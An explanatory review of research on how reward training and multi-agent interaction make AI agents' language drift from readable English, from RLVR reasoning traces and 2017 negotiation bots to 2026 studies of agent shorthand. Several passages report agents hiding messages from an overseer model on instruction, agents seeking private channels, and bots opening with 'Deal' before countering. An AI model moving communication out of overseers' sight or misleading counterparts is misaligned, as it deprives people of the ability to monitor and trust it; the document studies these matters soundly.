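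Measurements of training runs support that caution. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of an RLVR-trained model with those of the original model, using traces that the trained model had written. One training method had no KL penalty, yet it left the probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions. A more restrictive method left them almost unchanged at more than 98%. Where the probabilities did change, training mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already likely under the original model. SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions.

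That last result is the reverse of what one might expect from the theorems, but it doesn't contradict them, because they compare worst cases. SFT can change a model a lot while pulling it towards human examples. The Qwen team's figures don't show that grammar is safe, since changing one token in ten would be enough to produce a noticeable dialect. They do suggest that, on maths problems, ordinary RLVR selects among familiar continuations and seldom produces new ones.

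*The Invisible Leash?* (2025) similarly reports that models trained with current RLVR mostly keep to answers the original model could already find, and lose access to more correct solutions than they gain. By Sullivan and Koller's measure, this narrowing can count as drift even if every remaining solution is in perfect English.

### What the measure counts as language

This problem is most serious for Theorem 3, as a simple calculation shows. The calculation is not in Sullivan and Koller's paper. Suppose people answer a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time. A model errs with probability e. When it is right, it writes exactly the sort of trace that a person who got the question right would write, and when it is wrong, it writes like a person who got it wrong. Its language is as human as language can be. Yet its drift is

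0.6 ln(0.6/(1 − e)) + 0.4 ln(0.4/e).

The drift is zero when e = 0.4, the human error rate, about 1.2 when e = 0.01, and about 2.1 when e = 0.001. It grows without limit as e approaches zero. The model that wrote gibberish half the time had a drift of 0.69, so by this measure it is closer to human language than a model that writes plain English and is nearly always right.

Theorem 3 is therefore true, but the conflict it establishes is between being right and matching people, including their errors. If one compared the model's successful attempts only with people's successful attempts, a model that always gave the right answer, with a trace that a successful person might have written, would have full reward and no drift.

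Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this. They concede that the drift in Theorem 3 can come entirely from changes in the answers while the traces stay the same, but maintain that this is still language drift. Their example is a task that people usually fail. Human traces on it mostly lead to wrong answers, so a model that wrote the same traces and then answered correctly would have to be using the words in a different sense. That fairly describes meaning shift, but it doesn't cover a model that has learned to write the traces people write when they succeed.

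If no person has solved a problem, there may be no successful human traces to imitate, and it is unclear whether a network of limited size could reach the answer in readable English. The theorems don't settle this question because they put no limit on what a model can compute, so their perfect model doesn't need a trace.

Sullivan and Koller also concede that they don't know how steep the trade-off is. A little drift may be enough for an acceptable reward. In the 60% example, raising the cap from 1.2 to 2.1 would improve accuracy by less than one percentage point.

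Attempts to keep models reasoning in a particular language give some idea of how much preserving grammar might hurt performance, though the results differ. Training for accuracy can make a model that reasons in a less common language switch to the one that dominated its pretraining. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that a reward for staying in the intended language reduces the gain in accuracy by up to about 30%. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* cites a case among small models where such a reward restored the language without reducing accuracy. Sullivan and Koller point to DeepSeek, which found that a penalty for language mixing made traces easier to read but hurt performance. These experiments are only a rough guide to the effect of preserving grammar, because a model that switches to English is still moving towards a human language, the one it knows best.

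### The experiment

If RLVR only permits drift, something else must cause it. Sullivan and Koller hypothesise that drift is a side effect of learning to do something new. When the original model can already do a task, training only has to make its existing good behaviour more frequent, which they call behaviour sharpening, and the language stays the same. When it can't, training has to find new behaviour, and the language may change too because nothing rewards the wording.

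They tested this on three base models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and no training beyond pretraining. The task was GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. These models are weak enough for school maths to stand in for a frontier problem, and GSM8K includes written solutions that SFT can use. They trained each model with RLVR and, separately, with SFT, using five random seeds per method, for 30 runs in all. They applied no length penalty but capped responses at 256 tokens.

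To measure drift without knowing P, they used legibility. They cut each trace off at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through, and asked three other small models to guess the final answer from the part they could see. These models didn't see the question, so they couldn't solve it themselves. A guess counted if it matched the trace's final answer, whether or not that answer was right. In a second test, of "self-legibility", the readers were the other four runs of the same model and training method.

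| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After SFT | Trace legibility, RLVR minus SFT | Self-legibility, RLVR minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The legibility scores are areas between two curves, so they show direction and relative size but are not percentages. A negative score means that the RLVR traces were harder to follow, as they were for Llama and Gemma. There was almost no difference for Qwen. Because higher accuracy alone might make a model easier to read, the researchers repeated the comparison with versions of similar accuracy. The trace-legibility scores hardly changed, at −0.28 for Llama, −0.18 for Gemma and 0.01 for Qwen.

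Qwen was also the only model that could already do much of the task. After answering, the untrained models went on to invent and answer further questions, and the automatic check used only the last answer. Qwen's first answer was correct in 41% of cases where it gave more than one, and its only answer was correct in another 20%. About two-thirds of its improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop after answering, whereas Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems.

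The results fit the hypothesis, but three models are too few to establish it. Qwen differs from the other two in size and pretraining data as well as starting ability, and any of these could affect how its traces read. Gemma also doesn't quite fit, because the task was newest to it, yet it drifted less than Llama. Sullivan and Koller explain that a model which rarely succeeds gets few useful updates, and the arithmetic supports this. Going by their last answers, Gemma started with a success rate of roughly 1% and Llama with roughly 2%. With 64 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 1% of the time would succeed at least once on 47% of problems, compared with 73% for a model that succeeds 2% of the time. If so, drift would be greatest on tasks that a model can only just manage.

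The self-legibility scores suggest that separate runs drifted in different directions. In both the Llama and Gemma families, models trained by RLVR were worse at following each other's traces than models trained by SFT. If this holds for larger models, a developer couldn't count on a sister model to read a drifted trace. But there is a simpler explanation for part of the gap. The SFT runs all copied the same written solutions, so we would expect them to understand each other well, whereas the RLVR runs had no common text to copy. A comparison with the untrained models would help show how much RLVR reduced understanding.

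Most of the sample RLVR traces are plain, repetitive English, and they tend to be longer than the SFT ones. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 to groom a newly adopted dog and offers a 30% discount. The SFT model works out the discount and subtracts it. The RLVR model writes "The total cost of the dog is $100", takes off the discount and concludes that the grooming costs $70. Sullivan and Koller regard this as a change in what the words refer to, but it could equally be a mistake by a very small model. To show a shift in meaning, they would need to find the same model repeatedly using "the cost of the dog" for the price of a service.

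Wordiness may also have affected the legibility test. If a trace restates the facts of the problem before calculating anything, a reader needs to see a larger share of it to work out the answer than if it starts calculating at once. A reader who sees only the first 60% would do worse on the wordier trace even if every sentence were clear. The readers may also have been more familiar with the style of GSM8K's solutions, which the SFT models had learned to imitate.

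Sullivan and Koller tested whether the traces affected the model's answers. When they replaced a trace with one of similar length from another problem, the model became much less likely to give its original answer. The text was therefore not mere padding, but this doesn't show that the unusual wording was useful.

They acknowledge that the drift they observed is milder than in some frontier models, that they used only one dataset, and that they have not tested Theorem 3 by experiment. They plan to add more datasets and an experimental test of the theorem in later versions. Training a single model on both easy and hard problems would be a sharper test of the hypothesis about new tasks, because only the difficulty would differ.

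## What happened when early agents learned to talk by reward?

Researchers saw reward change the language machines use well before RLVR. Between 2017 and 2021, several teams trained small neural networks to solve tasks together by exchanging words or symbols. Even the 2021 agents had under three million parameters each, several hundred times fewer than the models that Sullivan and Koller trained. Agents built on large language models have since replaced these small networks.

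Some of these agents had to invent a language, while others learned from human text before they were trained for a reward. Only the second group could drift away from human language, but the codes the first group invented show what reward produces when there is no human language to preserve.

### Agents that start with no language

In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017), Mordatch and Abbeel placed simulated agents on a flat surface with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting the red agent to go to the blue landmark. At each step it could send one of 20 symbols, none of which had a preset meaning. All the agents shared a reward for meeting the goals.

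The agents came to use one symbol for each action and one for each colour, so a typical message was a pair that the researchers labelled "GOTO GREEN". The action usually came first, because the listener could start moving towards the middle of the landmarks before it knew which one to visit. When there was only one landmark, the agents developed no symbol for it.

This orderly language needed some help. According to OpenAI's *Learning to communicate*, agents with large vocabularies ended up packing a whole sentence into a single symbol. Mordatch and Abbeel therefore added a reward for reusing popular symbols. If the agents have sent n symbols so far, and n_k of them were symbol k, sending k again earns

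ln( n_k / (α + n − 1) ),

where α is a constant. With α at 1, a symbol that makes up half of all messages costs 0.69 to send, and one that makes up a hundredth costs 4.6. Combining a few common symbols is therefore cheaper than keeping a rare one for each sentence.

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) showed how much depends on restrictions like this. In its game, an answerer saw one of 64 possible objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. A questioner could not see the object but had to name two of its features, such as colour and shape. Each network sent one symbol per round for two rounds, and training rewarded both networks when the questioner got the two features right. The researchers held out a fifth of the objects for testing.

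| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Kept | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Kept | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | Erased each round | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a kind of serial number for the object. An object could have more than one number. For example, 14 followed by 31 meant a red filled triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. A code like this has no entry for a new object. Even with 12 answer symbols, enough for one per possible feature, the meaning of an answer still depended on the task and the round.

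In the last setting, four symbols over two rounds gave 16 possible answers, just enough for every combination of two features. Without a memory, the answerer also couldn't give a symbol one meaning in the first round and another in the second. The networks settled on one question symbol for each feature and used the replies consistently. For example, 1 in reply to the colour question always meant blue. An outsider could learn this code from a list of three questions and twelve answers.

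Because the researchers restricted vocabulary and memory together, it is hard to tell which restriction mattered more. But all three codes earned full reward in training, so the reward did not favour the one an outsider could learn.

### The Facebook negotiation bots

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues started from human language instead. They collected 5,808 written negotiations in which two people divided up books, hats and balls that each valued differently. A network learned to imitate these dialogues and then trained by negotiating with another network, with its score as the reward.

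When both networks kept learning, they diverged from human language, so the researchers trained only one and kept the other as a fixed imitation of a person. This removes much of the incentive for a private code, since a fixed partner will never learn what a new word means. The researchers also added one update on human dialogues after every four updates from reinforcement learning.

Some divergence remained. The model's perplexity on human messages, roughly the number of equally likely options for each word, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues note that the increase may reflect different bargaining decisions as well as worse English.

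A fixed partner also has weaknesses that training can exploit. The reward-trained network beat the imitator by 7.1 points to 4.2 on average, but lost to people by 4.3 to 5.0. A version that also simulated the rest of the conversation before each message sometimes opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. It was still using plain English, but these words no longer committed it to accepting an offer. In the human dialogues, such openings usually came at the end of a negotiation, so the model may have learned that they made acceptance more likely.

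The messages that made the bots famous were much stranger. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example "i i can i i i everything else", which supposedly meant "I'll have three, and you have everything else". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, similarly explained in Big Think's *Facebook Catches Two Chatbots Speaking Their Own Language* that an agent might repeat "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item.

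That is plausible, but the published paper does not test it, and some of the repetition may have served no purpose. Kahn calls the private language the most efficient way for the bots to negotiate, but it can't have been the shortest, because counting by repetition takes more words than "three". There was also little reason for it to be short, because the reward was the negotiating score, with no penalty for length.

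In the summer of 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down after they invented a language, and many implied that the researchers were frightened. Mike Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic and the project was still running. The team had stopped some experiments because it wanted bots that could negotiate with people. In a post that BOOM quotes, Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" for confusing a change of parameters with unplugging an AI. The divergence was real, and the researchers had mentioned it in their paper as a practical problem.

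### English as a go-between

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) designed a game in which they could measure this kind of divergence. One network translated French image captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had first learned from human translations of talks. The researchers then trained them together, rewarding the first network when its English made the second more likely to produce the correct German. The reward did not depend on the quality of the English.

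They scored both translations by BLEU, which measures, from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation. They also tried two additions to the reward. One was a score from a language model trained on Wikipedia, which was higher for more probable English. The other was from a model that scored how well the English matched the image.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
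|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second network learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, reward for German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With the image reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With the language-model reward | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With both rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

When the reward depended only on the German, the English score fell by more than half while the German score improved. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the English message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The second network still produced a good German sentence about an older man, although it gave him a black shirt instead of a jacket. In one run, "punk" came to mean "child", although no training text had used the word that way. It appeared in 15 of the 35 test captions where the human English had "child".

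Drift affected grammatical words most. When the human translation contained "to", the drifted messages included it 22% of the time, compared with 62% when training used both extra rewards. For nouns, the difference was smaller, at 38% compared with 43%. These omissions didn't make the messages short, although they look like the ones people make in notes. Without a limit, the first network repeated words so much that the researchers had to cap each message at the length of the French sentence.

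The German scores cast doubt on the idea that success requires drift. Training only the second network left the English unchanged and raised the German score from 16.30 to 22.37, which was most of the improvement. Letting the English drift added about two points, and using extra rewards to keep it closer to human English added another three. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards help by leaving fewer possible codes to search. These rewards also add information that the plain reward lacks, especially from the images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of good English. But it does show that training can settle on a drifted code when a more readable one would work better.

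Of the two additions, the language model checks only fluency, so on its own it would accept a fluent sentence about democracy in reply to a picture of elephants. The image reward checks the subject, but without the language model it did little to protect the wording.

### Structure, meaning and interpretation

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) distinguished three levels of drift. In their referential game, a speaker describes one of two images and a listener has to pick it out. The images were cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny.

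Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar. One speaker learned to write captions and then trained on the listener's success. After that training, it produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. The measure of structural drift was the log probability of a message under an ordinary language model. It fell from about −9 for the original captions to −442 without a KL penalty, but only to about −12 with one.

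Semantic drift is a mismatch between a message and what it describes, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. To detect it, researchers used a language model that took both the image and the message as input, and counted how many words the message shared with human captions.

In pragmatic drift, the trained listener and a person interpret the same message differently. This can happen even when the message is fluent and true. To show this, the researchers restricted the speaker to captions that people had written for the target image. In one case it chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both images. A person could only guess which image was meant, but the listener picked the right one. The caption had apparently come to convey something more to the listener, perhaps that Mike's hat was yellow or that the image was darker.

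As the researchers allowed more of the two networks to change during training, the listener's success rose from 88% to 96%, while people's fell from 92% to 88%. The loss was small, but a check on grammar or truth would have missed it because every message was a correct human caption. The only way Lazaridou and colleagues found to measure it was to have people play the game and compare their results with the listener's.

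In the extreme case, a speaker that had never learned English reached 98% with its trained listener and 50% with people, which is chance.

### Learning from a copy

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, proposed a remedy based on how languages pass between generations. It repeats three steps:

1. Copy the current model, the student, to make a teacher.
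2. Train the teacher on the task reward for a short time, and have it write messages for many examples.
3. Train the student to imitate those messages, then start again with the improved student.

Imitating a drifted teacher may reduce the drift, because a student with limited practice should pick up regular patterns more easily than odd exceptions. One result gives this some support: a language model usually assigned higher probability to the students' English after imitation than to their teachers' English. In a simpler game, imitation protected less against drift when students copied the teacher's full probabilities for too long.

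In the French–English–German game, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.32 BLEU points but lowered the English score by 10.2 points. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its starting level. When the researchers stopped the procedure partway and went back to ordinary training, the English score began to drop at once, so the procedure protected English only while it was in use.

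The main alternative was to keep training on human translations alongside the task. English still drifted when the human text had a low weight, and German improved less when the weight was high. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) later found that this method also collapsed suddenly after about 150,000 steps, and that a higher weight on the human text only delayed the collapse. By then, the updates from the task and from the human text had started to change the model in opposite directions.

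Seeded iterated learning had a weakness too. Its models wrote acceptable English but had become worse at predicting what people write, giving real human translations a lower probability. The team then combined the methods by giving human text only to the teacher. This avoided the collapse and achieved the best English score, though it still predicted human translations less well than training on human text throughout.

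### A listener with many tasks

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) tried instead to remove the incentive for private meanings. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, they trained one executor, which carries out instructions, with several instructors that had different tasks.

They first proved a result for a very small game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". The executor reads the message and presses a button. In the first task, a triangle calls for red and a square for blue. Let θ_I be the probability that the instructor sends the message naming the right button, and θ_E the probability that the executor presses the button named. They succeed with probability

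θ_I θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E).

The second term causes the problem because it rewards both agents when their errors cancel, which happens when the instructor names the wrong button and the executor presses the other one. Training moves θ_I in proportion to θ_E − 1/2, and θ_E in proportion to θ_I − 1/2. If the two probabilities add up to less than 1 at the start, both end at zero. The pair then succeeds every time, but with "push red" meaning blue. This can happen even if the executor starts out mostly right, for instance when θ_E is 0.7 and θ_I is 0.2.

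Adding a second task can prevent drift. In this task, a triangle calls for blue and a square for red, and a separate instructor starts with the same habits as the first. Both instructors mostly send "push blue" for a triangle, which teaches the executor that "push blue" means red in the first task and blue in the second. These lessons cancel out, so the executor keeps its original leaning. The instructors adapt to that leaning and start to reinforce the ordinary meaning. Jacob and colleagues prove that an executor which starts above one half never drifts in this game.

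Agents benefit from a private meaning when the speaker's errors match the listener's, but a listener that serves several tasks can't match every speaker's errors at once. The tasks must differ, because two copies of the same task would not cancel each other out. The proof also assumes that the tasks are exactly opposite and that each agent has a single parameter, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't guarantee that it works elsewhere.

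The researchers then tested the idea in a strategy game, where an instructor chose from 500 common human instructions and an executor controlled an army. The grammar was fixed, so only the meanings could drift. They created different tasks by changing the units' strengths. To test for drift, they paired each executor with an instructor it had not trained with. The table gives the percentage of games won.

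| New instructor | Single-task executor | Single-task executor, three times the games | Multitask executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates people | 48.4 | 59.2 | 60.7 |
| Trained under rules D | 74.8 | 85.9 | 88.3 |
| Trained under rules E | 57.5 | 68.7 | 72.9 |
| Trained under rules F | 73.2 | 83.8 | 87.3 |

Most of the apparent benefit of multitask training, 12 to 15 percentage points, may have come from extra practice. The multitask executor trained on three sets of rules, with the full number of games for each, so it played three times as many games in total. Compared with the middle column, which is the fairer comparison, its advantage is only 1.5 to 4.2 points.

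A more direct test checked whether the executor built the unit that an instruction named. Multitask training reduced the probability of building the wrong unit, summed over unit types, from 2.98 to 1.98. Some drift remained. Spearmen were slightly stronger than swordsmen, so an executor that built spearmen when told to build swordsmen tended to win more often. Jacob and colleagues suggest that this made the meaning of "swordman" drift further than that of other words.

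### What carries over to large language models

The incentive is what carries over most clearly to later systems. If training rewards only the joint result and changes both writer and reader, the pair earns the same reward whether their shared understanding is right or wrong. The remedy of holding one side fixed is harder with a reasoning trace, because the same network writes and reads it. Developers could freeze one of two separate agents, but this can limit what the pair learns. In Lu and colleagues' translation game, German improved by only 5.3 points with the first network frozen, less than half the gain from training both.

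Pragmatic drift also remains a concern, since better grammar does not prevent it. A large model has more ways to write a fluent sentence that means something extra to its partner, but it also has more ways to state the extra information in English, so it has less need for a private convention.

The speed and severity of the collapse are much less likely to carry over to large models. Before joint training began, the translation networks had learned English from a narrow set of texts and still made many mistakes. A large model starts with far better English and uses it for many tasks, and the Qwen team's measurements suggest that RLVR can improve such a model without changing most of its word choices. Kottur and colleagues' agents, which invented their codes from nothing, are even less comparable to large models.

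Kahn distinguishes more sharply between the old bots and current agents. In early 2026, agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared to ask for private channels, and the press again warned of a secret language. Kahn argues that these agents were probably imitating science fiction and human forum posts, because language models learn mostly from human text, with only a little reinforcement learning, and do not learn while in use. That explanation is reasonable, though people may have written some of the posts.

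It is weaker as a general reason to expect no drift. Reinforcement learning now takes up a much larger share of training for some models, as Lambert's figures for Beam show, and Kahn accepts that agents which learn mainly this way might well develop private codes. Agents can also change what words mean without further training. The groups in Baronchelli's guessing game developed their own uses of "red" and "green" just by playing together.

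## Do language-model agents invent shorthand when they work together?

In most experiments with language-model agents, as in Baronchelli's guessing game, the models' parameters stay fixed while the text they read changes, such as earlier messages, the results of earlier rounds and any notes the agents keep. A model that has read fifty messages containing "cold read" is more likely to write "cold read" itself, in the sense those messages gave it. If someone clears the agents' memory, they lose the convention and go back to the English they started with, unless a developer has trained a new model on their logs in the meantime.

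An experiment is better evidence of drift when its designers did less to prompt agents to use shorthand. Some researchers told agents to invent a code. Others penalised long messages and left the wording to the agents. A few gave agents unrelated work and then read the messages they exchanged.

### Codes made to order

Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, used a referential game like Lazaridou and colleagues'. The sender and receiver were both models that handle images as well as text. They saw the same ten images in different orders, so the sender couldn't identify an image by its position. The images were flags (some real, some made up), photographs, or computer-generated arrangements of simple shapes. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, and each result is an average over 300 rounds.

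In the first test, the sender used ordinary language within a length limit. When the limit was one word, some models made up words without being asked. GPT-4o described photographs as "Laptopcat" and "Surfdog", which most people could decode, and flags as "blorple" and "ragolay", which mean nothing in English. The table gives the results for one-word messages.

| Model | Correct, flags | New words, flags | Correct, shapes | New words, shapes |
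|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 46% | 50% | 64% |
| Qwen2-VL | 70% | 0% | 51% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 22% | 54% | 0% |
| Pixtral | 9% | 75% | 11% | 55% |

Inventing words brought no obvious benefit. On the shapes, GPT-4o invented nearly two-thirds of its words and did no better than Qwen, which invented none. Pixtral invented the most on flags, and its receiver did no better than chance. The receiver also did no better than chance with 100 words, so the inventions did not cause the failure. A strange new word in a log is therefore weak evidence that agents share a code. Senders also nearly stopped inventing words once they had two words to work with.

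Carmeli and colleagues then told GPT-4o to write a concise lexicon for the ten images and describe the target with it. With descriptions of about ten characters, a receiver that had been told about the code picked the right flag 89% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary language of the same length. The character count excludes the lexicon. Since each round used new images, the agents would almost certainly have written less overall in English. The lexicon could reduce the total only if they kept using it.

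A receiver that didn't know about the code and read the messages as ordinary language was less accurate, by 10 to 15 percentage points on average for flags and by 30 to 40 for shapes. It still scored far above chance on flags, so much of that code must have been guessable from English.

The researchers also told senders to make their messages opaque to an overseer model. Pairs of GPT-4o agents could communicate under this instruction without exchanging lexicons. Sender and receiver each invented its own lexicon for the same images, and the receiver found the right flag in up to 71% of rounds and the right photograph in up to 60%, about 30 percentage points better than the best pairs of different models. Two copies of one model probably invent similar codes because they have the same tendencies, so another copy may well be able to decode them. Sullivan and Koller's models had more trouble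 understanding one another, but they came from separate training runs.

*When LLMs Develop Languages* (Pei, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a method, Communicative Language Symbolism Routing, in which models invent compact codes for reasoning through exam questions and maths problems. Each code is a written card that lists symbols, a simple grammar and rules for use.

1. A model sees a few dozen solved problems and invents several codes meant to save tokens.
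2. It answers a new batch of problems in each code.
3. The software picks out the correct answers that took the fewest tokens.
4. The model reads those answers, together with the codes behind them, and writes improved codes. The best of the old ones survive unchanged.
5. The cycle repeats until the codes stop improving.

For each new question, the model chooses which code or codes to use. This took between a sixth and a third as many generated tokens as ordinary step-by-step reasoning, with no loss of accuracy.

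The model's parameters never change, but there is still optimisation pressure because codes survive by scoring better or using fewer tokens. The result is good evidence that some code can do a job as well as English with fewer tokens, which the argument for drift requires. But some of the saving may not come from symbols. The milder length penalty in *ExpThink* cut responses to about a third of their length without any invented code, so ordinary step-by-step reasoning evidently contains much that can be cut. The savings also exclude the tokens used to read the cards, which Pei and colleagues report separately because software can store the cards once and reuse them for many questions.

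The lay summary of *When LLMs Develop Languages* describes the codes as readable to the models "without caring about human readability", but they range from rigid, machine-like formats to something close to natural language. In *COGENT*, another method for communication between agents, the agents also coin terms for a task, but with explicit definitions, and the accepted terms are listed on a shared board. A person could read that board as easily as an agent could, so shorthand between agents doesn't have to be hidden from people.

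Agreeing on a code by trial and error is harder than these results suggest. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of GPT-5.4-mini the eight objects from the earlier coding example. The sender had to identify one of four candidates with a three-letter string from a three-letter alphabet, which allowed 27 messages. Its instructions were to develop a consistent code. After each of 200 rounds, both agents learned the right answer.

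With only a record of the last 20 rounds, the agents were right in 66% of the final 50 rounds, compared with 25% for guessing. Three-quarters of the objects still shared their usual message with another object, and the receiver relied on the four candidates to work out which was meant. Adding a private notebook made no difference at this setting (65%). With a list of code entries that agents edited one at a time, accuracy fell to 53% because old and conflicting entries piled up. Agents did best (83%) when the software kept a public table of successful messages that both could read. In a different setting, with 25 possible messages, agents with notebooks reached 87%.

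Three English words would presumably have settled nearly every round from the start. These results are averages over a few runs of a small model, but they suggest that agents are unlikely to develop an arbitrary code by accident when they have no place to agree on it.

### Working against the clock

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) is a platform for controlled experiments on how agents' language changes. Its main task is a medical emergency in which a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that emits sounds and colours, has fallen dangerously ill on Earth (Schmidt Sciences, *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages*, 2026). A stranger who knows nothing about Veyru medicine is with the patient, and an expert doctor who cannot see the patient is on the phone. The stranger has to report symptoms and the doctor has to give instructions, and the patient gets worse the longer they take.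 The agents repeat the task over many rounds. They developed a language under pressure in this task and in a second one, a game of "Spot the Differences".

The agents started in plain English. The researchers did not tell them to encode anything, and they had nobody to hide their messages from. *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) describes an instruction that began as a full sentence and shrank to "@D8fB" over several rounds. The other agent understood the string and acted on it. Even if the string takes several tokens, it takes far fewer than a sentence.

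Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that, to develop shorthand, agents needed pressure to be efficient, a "postmortem" between rounds in which they could agree on conventions, and a strong model. The importance of the postmortem fits Talebirad and colleagues' results, in which a shared table helped more than any private memory, and the need for a strong model may help explain why GPT-5.4-mini struggled. The postmortem's importance is also somewhat reassuring, because agents that never get to discuss how they talk should stay closer to English.

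Learning a code required much less than inventing one. New agents picked up an existing language just from seeing it in use, and took an active part in learning it. Weaker models that couldn't have invented the language could still learn it. A code could therefore outlast the agents that invented it and spread to systems that would never have developed one.

"@D8fB" could be part of a new language or English in code. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the languages were compositional, meaning that parts of a message carried parts of its meaning, and morphologically productive, meaning that agents could form new expressions from existing pieces. They were therefore more than lists of abbreviations, which need a separate entry for every message. But chess notation also has both properties, and a beginner can learn it from a page of English. If the agents agreed on their conventions in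 English during the postmortems, the log would contain the key to the code, and "shorthand" would be a better description than "new language".

Researchers could test this by giving people the postmortems and asking them to translate later messages. If people failed because the agents had started using old conventions to explain new ones, the case for a new language would be stronger. Weaker models learned the languages by watching, so a patient reader who followed from the first round might learn them too. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe the languages as incomprehensible to humans, which is fair for a string like "@D8fB" seen on its own.

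GlossoGen is the best evidence so far that language models will abandon readable English without being told to. It also resembles the experiments with pairs of people, although no human pair produced anything like "@D8fB". How often this would happen outside the laboratory depends on how many agents have a deadline, a repeated task and a chance to confer.

### Towns left to themselves

In September 2026, the New York company Emergence reported on agents that had no single task to speed up. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergence World* that most tests of agents resemble exams that finish within hours, whereas agents in use may run for weeks or months, so the company's researchers built a simulated world. In the project's second run, described by Fernández de Lis (2026) in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, eight towns of ten agents each ran for 16 days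 with real news, New York's weather and more than 120 tools. Seven towns each used a single model, and the eighth used a mixture. The agents also had a central bank and a reputation system, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026).

Within days, the researchers could not understand a large share of the messages in some towns. The share approached 55% in the Gemini town and 50% in the GPT town, and passed 40% in the Claude town. It reached 20% in the DeepSeek town but stayed below 5% for almost the whole run in the Qwen and Mistral towns. The Grok town collapsed on the fourth day.

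Several expressions caught on. In the GPT town, agents used "clean null" 863 times. Agents in the Claude town used "name-first" 1,065 times to mean taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it. In the mixed town, agents used "cold read" 1,472 times, or about nine times per agent per day, to mean an independent check that could settle a dispute. Agents used the most popular phrase, "ledger remembers who", nearly 5,000 times to warn that no action would go unpunished. SmarterArticles points out that agents with a reputation to lose have an obvious use for words about trust.

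Nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it, as Baronchelli (2026) notes in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. This makes the towns more natural than the Veyru task, but the cause is harder to identify. Baronchelli suggests that agents which remember earlier exchanges and need to coordinate use common expressions to save explanation. That is plausible, but the Qwen and Mistral agents had the same rules and stayed readable. Either models differ in how readily they compress, or the difference arose by chance. The results can't separate these explanations, because Emergence ran each town only once and the ten agents in a town read one another's messages, so they are not independent observations.

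SmarterArticles argues that the agents' language was compressed English rather than a cipher. A Claude agent described a document as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time." A reader who knows that "cold" reviewers are independent ones can work out that the document improved with each of three reviews. Fernández de Lis lists "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted" among the phrases that the researchers couldn't understand. SmarterArticles replies that demurrage is a real term for a charge on holding an asset and that "ghosted" is ordinary internet slang, but this doesn't explain what the valve was or what the sentence claimed. Both examples fit Baronchelli's description, in which some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon with no clear referent. Messages of the last kind may have been hard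 to read because they had little meaning.

Baronchelli rejects the claim in the headline of Fernández de Lis's article that the agents wanted to shut humans out, pointing out that nobody has shown that they invented an entirely new language or hid their conversations on purpose. Human teams develop jargon without wanting to exclude anyone, and a new employee often can't follow the chat of colleagues who have worked together for two weeks. We can't tell whether 55% is unusual without knowing how much of a human team's chat an outsider can follow.

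The quoted sentences may also be unrepresentative, since journalists have reason to pick the oddest ones. The counts are less affected by this kind of selection, but they rest on the same unpublished material. In September, SmarterArticles noted that Emergence had released its configuration files and replays of the towns but not the full transcripts behind the claims about language. Until other researchers can sample the messages at random, the percentages depend on the judgment of Emergence's own readers.

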